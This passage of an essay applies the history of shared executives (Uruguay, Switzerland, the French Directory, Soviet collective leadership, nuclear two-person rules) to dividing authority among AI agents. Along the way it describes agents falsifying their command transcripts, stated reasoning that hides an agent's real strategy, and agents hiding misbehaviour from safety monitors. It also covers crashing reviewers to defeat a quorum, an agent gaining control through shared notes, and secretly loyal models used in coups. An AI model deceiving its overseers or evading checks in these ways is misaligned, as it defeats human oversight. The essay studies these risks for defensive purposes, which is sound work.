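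Even so, three people couldn't read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The attackers had also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, an agent had run one command and made it look like another, though only on a small scale. Companies can make such falsification harder by keeping logs on systems that the agents can't reach.

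METR also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published account, although METR reported no important removals beyond those it noted. Accountability to outsiders is weaker when the company under investigation controls the evidence.

An agent's written reasoning gives investigators evidence that the minutes of a council meeting rarely contain, but Reid and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasoning may not match the strategy it follows. The reviewer might write that it approved a payment because the invoice matched an order, when the real cause was the letterhead. Investigators can test this by running the reviewer again with a different letterhead. However, in the TraceElephant tests, rerunning parts of a failed task raised accuracy on the decisive step only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

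### Removing an agent that can be copied

Dismissing an official removes that person from power, but shutting down an AI agent may achieve little, because the operator can start another from the same model a minute later, with the same flaw. Any agents the original launched may also keep running, so Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown order extend automatically to them. Revoking permissions is more reliable than shutting down one copy, provided the change applies to every copy.

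A developer can correct every copy of an agent by retraining it once, which no government can do with its officials. But retraining works only if the developer has found the real cause of the misbehaviour. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR argued that independent investigators should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root cause. A poor fix might teach agents to hide the behaviour, so Reid and colleagues advise against using safety monitors' scores as a reward in training.

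Since punishment does not deter an agent, deterrence has to work through people. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent its own identity and linking it to a named person who answers for it. If several departments share one agent or one account, investigators may be able to identify the agent at fault but not the person who set it to work. The owners' deposits in *AgentCity* serve a similar purpose.

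### Who is legally responsible

An agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Responsibility therefore has to fall on someone else, possibly the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed it, or the person who approved the action. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described the choice as "wide open" for harm to consumers.

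When deciding who is responsible, courts have often started with the company that offered the system to customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If an employee approves a harmful action without reading it, the employer will usually still have to compensate the victim.

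Deciding who should pay is harder when the customer brings the agent. According to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a post on a consultant's blog, Citi, PNC and Citizens say that customers are liable for what agents do with their accounts. Customers may well reply that they never agreed to a purchase. The bank can see what an agent spent but may not see what the customer authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

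Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant in a transaction received. These records can help in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) distinguishes authority to spend from authority to judge. A customer who lets an agent spend $500 on a flight has set a limit, but has not necessarily accepted every choice the agent makes within it.

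Fraud also complicates accountability, because a thief can now deceive an agent without contacting its owner. Regulation has not caught up with this, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by RUSI, a British security institute.

The law has a partial answer to the problem of many hands. In many legal systems, if two parties' faults combine to cause one loss, the victim can claim the whole amount from either of them, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. The victim gets compensation without first proving whose mistake mattered more.

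### A payment approved by two companies' agents

Suppose the bank runs the case handler but hires another company to run the payment reviewer. The bank owes a client $40,000. A thief emails the bank in the client's name with new account details. The handler believes the email and requests the payment, the reviewer approves it, and the money is lost.

Investigators first have to combine two sets of records. The bank's log shows an email, a request and an approval, but only the other company's log shows what the reviewer checked. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree in advance on shared identities for their agents and on a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each company would sign the entries for its own agents, which would commit the company to those entries but wouldn't prove that they are true.

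The combined records show that both agents accepted the new account details. The reviewer was at fault if the contract required it to check those details. If the contract required it only to confirm that the bank owed the client $40,000, it did its job, and nobody had assigned either agent to confirm the account with the client. Thompson would then look for the people at the two companies who had divided the work this way or had failed to notice the gap.

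Even if the contract did cover account details, the investigators still need to know why the reviewer approved them. If the bank didn't tell the reviewer that the details were new, it should change what it sends. If it did, and the reviewer trusted the email anyway, the reviewing company needs to correct its agent. If both agents use the same model, they may share the weakness, and perhaps only the model's developer can remove it. Until then, the bank can require a phone call to the client before its handler uses new account details.

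The client doesn't have to wait for the investigation, because paying a thief normally doesn't cancel the bank's debt to the client. The bank can then try to recover some of the money from the reviewing company under their contract. Either company might also claim against the developer, whose terms of use may limit what they can recover.

Splitting the loss equally can weaken both companies' reasons to prevent the next one, even though it may seem fair, much as Hamilton feared that divided blame would. Suppose phone calls to clients would cost $30,000 a year and prevent one $40,000 loss a year, a net saving of $10,000. If each company bears half of every loss, the calls save each only $20,000, so neither will pay for them alone. The companies could agree to share the cost of the calls, or their contract could put the whole loss on whichever of them can prevent it more cheaply.

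## Stability: whether divided authority lasts

After a loss like this one, the bank might decide that a second agent is more trouble than it is worth and let the case handler pay alone. A division of authority protects people only while it lasts. It is stable if it persists in practice as well as in the written rules. Collegial executives have ended in three main ways:

- Seizure by a member: someone who shares power takes all of it, as Uruguay's president did in 1933.
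- Removal by outsiders: voters, legislators or soldiers abolish the shared office. Uruguay's voters did so in 1966.
- Survival on paper: people still fill the offices, but one person decides. Rome kept appointing consuls for more than five centuries after Octavian had taken control of the state.

The end of divided authority is hardest to notice when the division still exists on paper, because a list of officeholders doesn't show that anything has changed. At the bank, the payment reviewer might still sign every payment after someone had told it to approve whatever the handler sent. A better test is what happened the last time one holder of authority refused something. If the action went ahead anyway, the division had probably already ended.

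### Uruguay's president and council, 1919 to 1933

Twenty-three people served as president in Uruguay's first forty years of independence, and only eight of them had won a constitutional election, according to Chasquetti's *Tres experimentos constitucionales*. Two parties, the Colorados and the Nationals, fought repeated civil wars over the office. For a time they kept the peace by dividing territory. From 1872 an unwritten agreement let the Nationals run four of the country's departments, and a pact in 1897 raised this to six. The arrangement ended in 1904, when Batlle's government defeated the Nationals in another war.

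Batlle studied Swiss government during a stay in Europe and published his plan for a council of nine in 1913. The Nationals suspected he wanted to keep his own party in power. Under his plan, voters would have replaced one member a year, so the opposition would have had to win at least four elections in a row to gain a majority. Many Colorados opposed the plan too. Batlle's opponents won the election for a constitutional convention in July 1916, but his supporters won the legislative election six months later. Each side now controlled one body and could frustrate the other, so in 1917 they agreed to keep the president and add a council.

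From 1919 the president commanded the armed forces and ran foreign affairs and the interior ministry. The nine-member council ran most other things, including education, industry and public works. Voters replaced a third of its members every two years. The winning party took two of every three seats and the runner-up took one. The president could object to the council's bills on taxes, the budget and foreign trade, and the council then needed six of its nine votes to override his objection.

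This worked tolerably well while the economy grew. Chasquetti notes that the presidents of 1922 to 1928 belonged to small factions or none, kept a low profile and let the council lead. But Uruguay held some kind of national election almost every year, so different parties and factions came to control the presidency, the council and the two chambers of parliament. The council's members included former presidents and the Nationals' leader, Luis Alberto de Herrera. Their quarrels fascinated the public but had little to do with the council's routine work.

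Gabriel Terra became president in 1931, during the Great Depression. By then hardly anyone supported the compromise. Batlle's followers wanted to abolish the presidency, and most of the Nationals wanted to abolish the council. Either change legally required a two-thirds vote in both chambers of two successive legislatures. In early 1933 Terra proposed a referendum on reforms that included abolishing the council, but his opponents in parliament blocked it. He then used emergency measures, which parliament rejected. On 31 March he carried out a coup with the support of Herrera's wing of the Nationals and some of the smaller Colorado factions.

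The constitution divided authority by task and gave the president command of the army, which helped Terra win his dispute with the council. The council could refuse his bills but had no means of stopping his soldiers. The very demanding rule for amendments may also have done harm by leaving people who wanted to change the constitution with no realistic lawful way to do so.

### A council without a president, 1952 to 1967

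Uruguay went back to a single president, who governed with a cabinet. In 1951 a Colorado president from Batlle's faction, Andrés Martínez Trueba, agreed with Herrera to try a council again, this time without a president alongside it. Herrera had helped to overthrow the first council, but his party had lost the presidential elections of 1946 and 1950. According to a colleague, he spoke of the new council as a way to get into the neighbour's henhouse and eat a few of the hens. Some Colorados wanted to prevent a second presidency for Batlle's nephew. Voters approved the change without much enthusiasm. Alisky reports in *El rechazo del sistema de presidencia pluralista por los partidos políticos uruguayos* that about 430,000 of more than a million voters took part, and the majority was about 34,000.

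The winning party got six of the nine seats and the runner-up three. The council decided by majority, and the chair rotated each year among the winning party's members. The council could act quickly when a problem was simple. During a violent transport strike in 1952, it immediately asked parliament for special powers, and the buses were soon running again. It was much slower to deal with the economy. In 1959 it spent several weeks studying advice from the International Monetary Fund before proposing very modest cuts.

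By then Uruguay's economy was in serious trouble. Synthetic fibres were replacing wool, one of its main exports. Inflation had reached 35% by the 1962 election and was above 50% a year from 1963 to 1967, according to Country Studies' *Economic Crisis and Decline*, and there was a banking crisis in 1965.

The council was also divided. The Nationals won the 1958 election, ending 93 years of Colorado government, but two factions split their six seats equally. A decision needed five of the nine votes, so to pass anything, each faction needed support from the other or from the three Colorados.

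Sacchi's *Partidos, fracciones y gobierno en el segundo colegiado (1952-1966)* examines the cabinets and important parliamentary votes under the three councils elected from 1954 on. Each government got its votes from its own party, including factions that had no seat on the council. The opposition's factions behaved in much the same way whether they had a seat or not, and Sacchi found no deals between factions of different parties. Supporters of the council had expected it to make the two main parties govern together. It gave them offices to share, but party loyalty counted for more. If the members of the council behaved as their colleagues in parliament did, the two National Party factions each had an effective veto from 1959 to 1963.

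In 1958 and 1962, voters rejected proposals to restore the presidency. In 1966 nearly every faction of both parties supported such a proposal, and it passed. The new president, Oscar Gestido, had an austerity programme ready within two weeks of receiving the International Monetary Fund's next report. But Alisky adds that the cost of living rose by 136% in 1967, more than in any year under the council.

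So the president decided faster, but the crisis continued. Chasquetti believes that Uruguay's politicians had learned from experience, by comparing the presidents of 1943 to 1951 with the council that followed. The comparison is not quite fair, because those presidents governed in prosperous years. One historian Chasquetti quotes calls the council an ideal scapegoat. Its slowness probably made the crisis somewhat worse, but it can't have caused the fall in demand for wool.

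Restoring the presidency did not protect democracy either. In 1973 President Juan María Bordaberry dissolved parliament with the army's support, and the dictatorship lasted until 1985. Presidents led all three of Uruguay's twentieth-century coups, in 1933, 1942 and 1973. The council that governed without a president never attempted one, although fifteen years is too short to prove much.

### A fictional Uruguay for comparison

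Many historians have blamed collegial executives for weakening democracy. David Altman's *Checking Executive Personalism* (2020) tested this claim on Uruguay, the only well-established democracy to have switched twice between a single leader and a collegial executive.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened to Uruguay without its councils. The synthetic control method estimates this by combining other countries into an imaginary one. Each country j gets a weight w(j), which can't be negative, and the weights add up to 1. The researcher chooses them so that the imaginary country resembles the real one as closely as possible before the change. The estimated effect in a later year t is the gap that opens between them:

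effect(t) = Y(t) − Σ w(j) · Y(j, t),

where Y is the outcome, in this case the level of democracy.

Suppose Uruguay scored 0.50 on a democracy scale before adopting a council, while country A scored 0.60 and country B 0.35. A mixture of 60% A and 40% B also scores 0.50. If B later rises to 0.45 and A stays the same, the mixture rises to 0.54. If Uruguay also rises to 0.54, the council seems to have made no difference. If we had only compared Uruguay before and after, we would have attributed the gain of 0.04 to the council.

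Altman found that the councils had no effect on Uruguay's level of democracy. This is believable for the 1930s, when Argentina and Brazil also had coups under single presidents. The finding contradicts the usual accusation that the councils weakened democracy, but it gives no support to Batlle's hope that they would make it safer. It also comes from only one country and doesn't measure how well the councils managed the economy.

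### Switzerland since 1848

Switzerland's Federal Council has kept its seven seats through the Depression and two world wars. Linder and Mueller (2021) explain in *Swiss Democracy* that it did not start as a way for parties to share power. The Radicals, who had just won a short civil war against Catholic cantons, held every seat for more than forty years, so the council's early members had the advantage of belonging to the same party.

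From 1874, opponents of a new law could demand a referendum on it. The Catholic Conservatives used this right to defeat one Radical project after another. The Radicals' large majority in parliament was becoming useless to them, so in 1891 they offered the Conservatives a seat on the council. Other parties later gained seats for similar reasons, including the Social Democrats in 1943. From 1959 to 2003 the three largest parties had two seats each and a fourth had one, an arrangement the Swiss call the "magic formula". When the fourth party, the Swiss People's Party, became the largest, it got a second seat and the Christian Democrats lost one.

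Parties with a seat are expected to help find compromises that can survive a referendum, and their members share responsibility for what the council decides. The title of president passes to a different member each year and carries no power over the others. Parliament elects the seven members for four years and can't remove them by a no-confidence vote during that term, but it can decline to re-elect them. In 2007 it replaced Christoph Blocher, the dominant figure in the People's Party, with a less combative member of the same party.

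Switzerland weakened its checks in a crisis. In the 1930s groups on all sides used referendums to block laws, so parliament exempted many laws from referendums by declaring them urgent. During the Second World War the Federal Council had full emergency powers and issued about 1,800 ordinances, while parliament passed 220 laws and ordinances. The council's seven members could evidently make decisions quickly while sharing power. In 1949 voters restricted the use of urgent laws, most of which now lapse after a year unless the people approve them. Unlike Terra, who abolished his country's council, the Swiss kept theirs and suspended one check for a while.

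### Why similar councils fared differently

Uruguay did not reproduce Switzerland's results, even though modelling its councils on the Swiss one should have made that easy. In an earlier article, *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* (2008), Altman concluded that the same institutions had different effects because the two countries were different, and that countries cannot simply copy them. That conclusion does not settle which differences mattered.

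| | Uruguay, 1919–1933 | Uruguay, 1952–1967 | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine, beside a president | Nine | Seven |
| Who chooses them | Voters, a third every two years | Voters, all every four years | Parliament, every four years |
| Party seats | Two thirds to the winner, one third to the runner-up | Six to the winner, three to the runner-up | By custom, among the main parties |
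| Outcome | Coup by the president | Abolition by voters | Still governing |

The rules for sharing seats may have affected whether divided authority lasted. In Uruguay the runner-up got a third of the seats whether or not it cooperated. The other members could outvote it whenever they agreed, and it stood to win the next election if they governed badly. A Swiss party that refuses every compromise may still face its rivals in a referendum, and it has much less chance of taking over the whole government than Uruguay's runner-up had.

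Referendums may also have given unhappy voters different targets. Swiss voters can reject a single law and leave the council alone. In Uruguay, politicians and groups of citizens could put constitutional amendments to a vote, so voters could abolish the council itself. Switzerland was also richer and depended less on the price of a few farm products. With only two countries to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed.

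The Swiss case suggests that a check lasts longer if the people it slows down would lose something by removing it. The Radicals shared power because their opponents could otherwise defeat their laws. The bank's reviewer can't retaliate if the bank switches it off, but an outsider could. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover stolen payments unless a second agent had approved them, which would give the bank's managers a reason to keep the reviewer even when it annoyed them.

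### The French Directory

The Directory split power among five members to prevent another dictatorship after the Terror, when a small committee had sent thousands of people to the guillotine. But the main danger to the directors came from each other. In September 1797, after royalists did well in elections, three of the directors used soldiers to remove the other two and cancelled the results in dozens of departments.

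In 1799 one director, Emmanuel Sieyès, planned a coup with General Napoleon Bonaparte. The Directory needed at least three members present to make decisions. On 9 November Sieyès and an ally resigned, the plotters got a third director to resign, and soldiers held the remaining two. The quorum rule was meant to stop a minority from governing alone, but it let the plotters disable the government by removing three people. The next constitution created three consuls and gave nearly all the power to the first, Bonaparte.

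An attacker could similarly leave a panel of AI reviewers without a quorum by crashing enough of them. If the software lets payments through whenever too few reviewers respond, this would give the attacker control of the money.

### When allies can restrain a leader

The political scientist Milan Svolik has studied how leaders who share power come to hold all of it. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009), Svolik looked at 303 authoritarian leaders who had lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War. About two thirds fell to coups by insiders, so the people around a leader can be a serious threat. Svolik's model explains why the threat sometimes fails:

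1. A leader governs with allies and can try to take a little more power at their expense, for example by putting a loyal officer in charge of the police.
2. The allies see only imperfect signs that this is happening.
3. They can try to remove the leader, but they will suffer if they fail.
4. Each time the leader gains power and survives, a later attempt at removal becomes less likely to succeed.
5. Eventually the attempt is no longer worth the risk, and the leader has nothing more to fear from the allies.

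A simplified version with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the allies gain 10 if they remove the leader and lose 30 if they try and fail. With a probability p of success, an attempt is worthwhile if

10p > 30(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 75%. It starts at 90% and falls by 6 points each time the leader takes more power. After the first two steps it is 84% and then 78%, so the allies will still act if they notice. After the third it is 72%, and they won't. The leader therefore only needs the first two steps to go unnoticed. If the allies notice each step half the time, this happens in 25% of cases. If they notice 90% of the time, it happens in 1%.

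Svolik's later book, *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that regular meetings and fixed rules help preserve shared power because they make a leader's moves easier for the leader's allies to see. But they work only as long as those allies can still remove the leader.

The Soviet Union had a collective leadership several times. After Lenin died in 1924, a handful of senior Communists governed through the Politburo, the party's highest committee. Joseph Stalin was the party's general secretary, a post that many colleagues regarded as dull administrative work but that let him influence appointments throughout the party. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and by 1929 had defeated Bukharin too. Each victory left fewer people who could have stopped him. The Politburo still existed in the late 1930s, but it seldom met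 in full, and Stalin had several of its past and present members shot.

Stalin's successors acted sooner. Stalin died in March 1953, and by the end of June they had arrested Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the security police. In 1957 most members of the top committee tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev, the party's leader. He appealed to the much larger Central Committee, many of whose members he had promoted, and won. In 1964 his colleagues did remove him, and decided that one person should no longer lead both the party and the government. Leonid Brezhnev, who took over the party, gradually became the most powerful of them but never had Stalin's control over the others.

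These events fit Svolik's model well, but they are not an independent test of it, because theorists of dictatorship have long had Stalin in mind. Uruguay in 1933 fits less well. Terra made his demands openly, so the council had the information it needed, but it had no force of its own, and Terra's chance of success was high from the start.

### Why voters give up checks

Voters sometimes give ambitious leaders more power without their having to seize it. In Venezuela, 72% of those who voted in a 1999 referendum approved a constitution that strengthened the president and abolished one chamber of the legislature. Ecuador's voters approved similar changes in 2008, with 64% in favour, and Bolivia's voters strengthened their president in 2009, with 61% in favour.

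*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) offers an explanation based on bribery. In the model, most voters are poor and want the president to tax the rich and give the money to the poor. Checks stop the president from keeping a share of that money. But a president who makes nothing from office is cheap to bribe, and a small, well-organised rich group may pay the president to keep taxes low. A president without checks takes a share of the money but costs more to bribe.

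Suppose the taxes would raise 100. With checks, the poor get all 100 unless the rich bribe the president, in which case the poor get nothing. Without checks, the president keeps 30 and the poor get 70. If the chance of bribery is above 30%, the poor do better on average without checks. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect voters to give up checks where rich groups are good at influencing politicians and where incomes are very unequal.

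Acemoglu and colleagues found that the presidents of Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia all campaigned against a rich elite that they accused of controlling politics. This supports the general argument, but the researchers acknowledge that none of the presidents said checks make politicians cheaper to bribe, so the evidence for that part is weaker.

Deadlock may be a simpler reason. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023) tested this in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* with 243 people at a university in Uruguay. Each participant went through 14 situations in which a simulated executive and a simulated legislature each either proposed a reform or wanted to keep things as they were. The participant then chose between a rule that required both to agree to the reform and a rule that let the executive have its way but made the participant pay a cost, which stood for corruption. Most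 participants received neutrally worded instructions that did not mention politics.

Without a deadlock, giving the executive special powers brought only a cost, and participants did so 10% of the time. When the legislature was blocking a reform, the figure rose by different amounts:

| Who is blocking whom | Should participants drop the check? | Rise in special powers |
|---|---|---|
| The executive proposes only good reforms; the legislature opposes all reforms | Usually yes | 49 points |
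| Both always take the same side; the reform is good with a probability of 90% | Usually yes | 31 points |
| Both always take the same side; the reform is good with a probability of 20% | No | 19 points |
| The executive proposes every reform; the legislature blocks only bad ones | No | 10 points |

Forteza and colleagues had expected people to drop the check when this would help them, but not when it would let a bad reform through. In the last situation, the legislature's refusal proved that the reform was bad, but some participants overruled it anyway. Participants who had made mistakes on the practice questions were not clearly more likely to do this, so confusion doesn't seem to explain it.

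In every situation, the experimenters asked participants whether there was a deadlock, which may have made them pay more attention to deadlock. The 19-point rise is also not statistically significant under one stricter analysis. Still, the result fits Uruguay in 1966, when both parties told voters that the council was keeping the government from dealing with the crisis.

### Which of these dangers apply to AI agents

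Companies have not divided authority among AI agents for long enough to show how the division ends. There is some evidence about three ways it could fail: one agent may become much more capable than the others, one agent may control something they all need, or people may remove the check that the division provides.

**Unequal capability.** Rome's consuls had the same powers and roughly the same abilities, but a company may upgrade the agent that handles cases and keep an old model as the reviewer. If the length of the tasks that the best agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as the figures quoted earlier suggest, a reviewer a year behind can finish tasks only about a tenth as long as the handler can. Checking work is often easier than doing it, so the reviewer may still be useful, but it will probably miss more errors.

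In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how a capability gap affects oversight, using games in which weaker models oversaw stronger ones. They rated the models on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points in eleven games. They estimated that oversight of a system with such a lead would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate, but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw that the system had hidden in a program. These results are experimental evidence that a capability gap weakens a check, but they come from games and don't show that a stronger agent would try to take over a weaker one's role.

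One agent could gain power over the others by controlling the tools or memory they share. Stalin's post as general secretary was useful to him because everyone depended on the appointments that passed through it. The agent that launches the others, assigns their work or writes the notes they all read may hold a similar position. It could leave an inconvenient fact out of the notes, and a reviewer that relied on them would have no reason to object.

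Ali's bargaining games showed that an agent's position matters, since most of the failures came from the agent that controlled the ballot. But the games were too short to show an agent building up control over weeks. The Hugging Face attack lasted longer, but the agent that set up its main message board was stuck on a task rather than trying to take power. It is reasonable to worry that AI agents could seize power gradually, as Svolik describes, but there is little direct evidence of this so far.

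Operators can also, unlike Stalin's colleagues, return every agent's permissions to the original list each night, cancelling whatever an agent gained during the day. They can repeat Chen and colleagues' measurements every month to look for outcomes that used to need two parties and now need one. Neither precaution helps if an agent has obtained access that the operator doesn't know about.

Of the ways divided authority among agents could end, removal by people has the strongest evidence, partly because people decide whether agents must check one another, so research on how people behave applies directly. Forteza and colleagues' result suggests that a company whose agents often deadlock will be tempted to let one of them decide alone, sometimes even when the other was right to object. Removing the check is also very easy, since a Codex user can remove the need for approval by choosing Full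 Access, whereas Uruguay needed three national votes to abolish its second council.

Competition adds to the temptation. Suppose two companies each have a review that delays new products by a month. A company that drops its review takes $20 million in sales from a rival that keeps one, but expects to lose $5 million more through accidents. If the rival keeps its review, the company gains $15 million overall. If the rival has dropped its review, the company cuts its own loss from $20 million to $5 million by doing the same. Each company does better by dropping its review whatever the other does, but when both drop theirs, each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had kept them.

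AI developers have faced something like this choice. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving some testers days for work that had previously taken months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests faster. In the same month, it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly. In 2026, however, OpenAI delayed a model and paused training at considerable cost. So competition doesn't always lead developers to weaken slow checks, but they have openly planned for the possibility that it will.

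Making a check almost impossible to remove may not make it last. Uruguay's first council was protected in this way and fell to a coup, while the second, which was easier to abolish, ended with a lawful vote. The Swiss rule for urgent laws is a more promising model. Following it, a bank could let a manager switch off the payment reviewer for one day at a time. As with emergency access for an agent, someone who does not answer to the manager should control renewals.

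## Requiring the consent of several human overseers

Suppose the bank adds eight more payment reviewers, so that ten agents, including the case handler, must agree before any money moves. One administrator can edit the instructions of all ten. She tells the handler to request a payment to her own account and the reviewers to approve it, and the log shows ten approvals. The bank has divided authority among its agents, but one person still controls them all. If the agents refused her instruction, she could still retrain them, replace them with another model, or change the program that counts their approvals.

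Counting the people is more informative. For each agent, the bank can list everyone who could make it approve a payment, then find the smallest group of people who could obtain enough approvals. If five people each control two of the ten agents, a unanimity rule requires all five, and a six-of-ten rule requires three. One person who controls six agents can satisfy the six-of-ten rule alone, and the administrator can satisfy any quorum alone.

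Better software doesn't remove this problem. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a design for large companies in which only the layer that sets policy can expand what the agents may do. If the design works as intended, agents can't give themselves or each other more authority, but whoever writes the policy still can.

### When a seizure of power needed many people

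In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel soldiers took over the government district of Berlin. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and workers held a general strike. He gave up within a week.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group or even one person could do without the people who might refuse. They describe three ways this could happen:

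- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- The people who run an AI project train its models to be secretly loyal to them. The models pass security tests, and armies and ministries install them.
- A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons until they are strong enough to take over.

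Secret loyalty is the hardest of these to prevent by dividing authority among agents. If a government gave ten jobs to ten agents from one developer, all ten might be secretly loyal to the same conspirator. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want developers to audit models for secret loyalties and to share their most capable systems with several outside parties.

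This is a forecast about systems more capable than people, and much of it depends on governments choosing to hand over work that soldiers and officials now do. The need for human cooperation was also never a reliable safeguard. Terra found enough soldiers for his coup in Uruguay, and Stalin found enough officials to cooperate with him. But someone planning a coup has to worry about who will refuse, and that worry would disappear if every subordinate were an agent the planner could test in advance.

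### Training an AI system to refuse

Anthropic has tried to preserve the obstacle by training its Claude models to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, notes that people seizing power have needed "many hands". It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands, and to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.

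Anthropic forbids Claude from helping with the most extreme and flagrant attempts to seize power. In other cases, Claude must judge whether the attempt is legitimate. Anthropic suggests asking whether the method is widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check the resulting power, and whether the people involved are acting openly. Its guidance also covers a takeover from inside the company. If some staff bypass Anthropic's official processes for training and overseeing Claude, Claude no longer has to support their attempts to correct it.

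One objection is that the ability to refuse also gives an AI system power. If a government came to depend on Claude to pay its staff and supply its army, Claude's refusal could stop a lawful policy as easily as it could stop a coup. Soldiers who refuse orders have power too, but it is spread among thousands of people who decide individually. Copies of one model will mostly make the same decision, so a single misjudgement could stop the work everywhere at once. The developer also gains power over its customers, because it decides what the model learns to refuse.

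Anthropic keeps the refusal narrow. Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Anthropic argues against more active intervention because Claude often lacks context, somebody may be deceiving it, and its mistakes can repeat across many conversations. This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will start giving orders. It is less convincing where nobody else can do the work, because Claude's refusal then decides the outcome. Using several suppliers would reduce the dependence on one model, but it would also let a coup leader look for a model willing to help.

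An AI's refusal offers little protection against people who can train it not to refuse. Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety. The company says it has internal mechanisms to stop those processes from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and hopes to strengthen them. A commentary in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, which this document does not set out to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend, because circumstances will change and Anthropic will need to revise it. Both points seem right. Anthropic could keep the text easy to improve and still require more than one person to approve each change.

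### Two people and a nuclear weapon

The best-known rule of this kind protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) is meant to stop a lone person from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon, its launch system or a critical component.

Under the rule, the US Air Force requires both people to have passed a reliability screening programme, completed safety training and been assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. A violation occurs as soon as one person has the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon in a restricted area, even if that person touches nothing. The rule has an exception for emergencies that immediately threaten people's safety or a weapon's security, but military exercises don't count as emergencies.

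Distance helps enforce the rule for missile launches. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. The Air Force also uses code locks, so even two officers who conspired could not arm a weapon without an authorised code, which neither of them would have.

But the president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and the officers who turn the keys only confirm that the order is authentic. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this job, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

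The rule thus protects the country from a rogue officer but not from a rogue president. A company could make the same mistake with AI agents. It might require two engineers to sign every change to the agents' instructions, but only to confirm that the chief executive ordered it. This would protect the company from a rogue engineer but leave the chief executive in full control of the agents. The signatures would limit the chief executive only if the engineers were free to refuse a genuine order.

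### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make a site less secure.

Adding a guard can weaken security, partly because the new guard might be working for a thief. As with replicated agents, this risk matters most when each guard can do harm alone, and much less for a second signer who can't act without the first.

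Sagan also warned that people may be less careful when they think someone else is watching. Suppose a single guard spots 90% of intruders. Two guards who each spotted 90% independently would together spot 99%. But if each relies on the other and the individual rate falls to 65%, together they spot

1 − 0.35² = 87.75%,

which is worse than one guard alone. In this example, the second guard makes the site safer only if each still spots more than about 68%.

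An organisation that feels better protected may take more risks. For instance, a company that adds a second approver might give its agents more access and end up no safer than before.

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can backfire, not that they usually do. But several checks have failed together in practice. In August 2007, airmen at a base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles along the way, but for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing.

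Requiring two officers to turn their keys protects against one kind of carelessness, because the launch can't proceed if either officer does nothing. A guard who does nothing, by contrast, may go unnoticed. Requiring two people to approve an AI agent's request doesn't give the same protection, because a careless person can click "approve" in a second without reading the request.

### How carefully people review agents' requests

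Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command partway through. Only 143 refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

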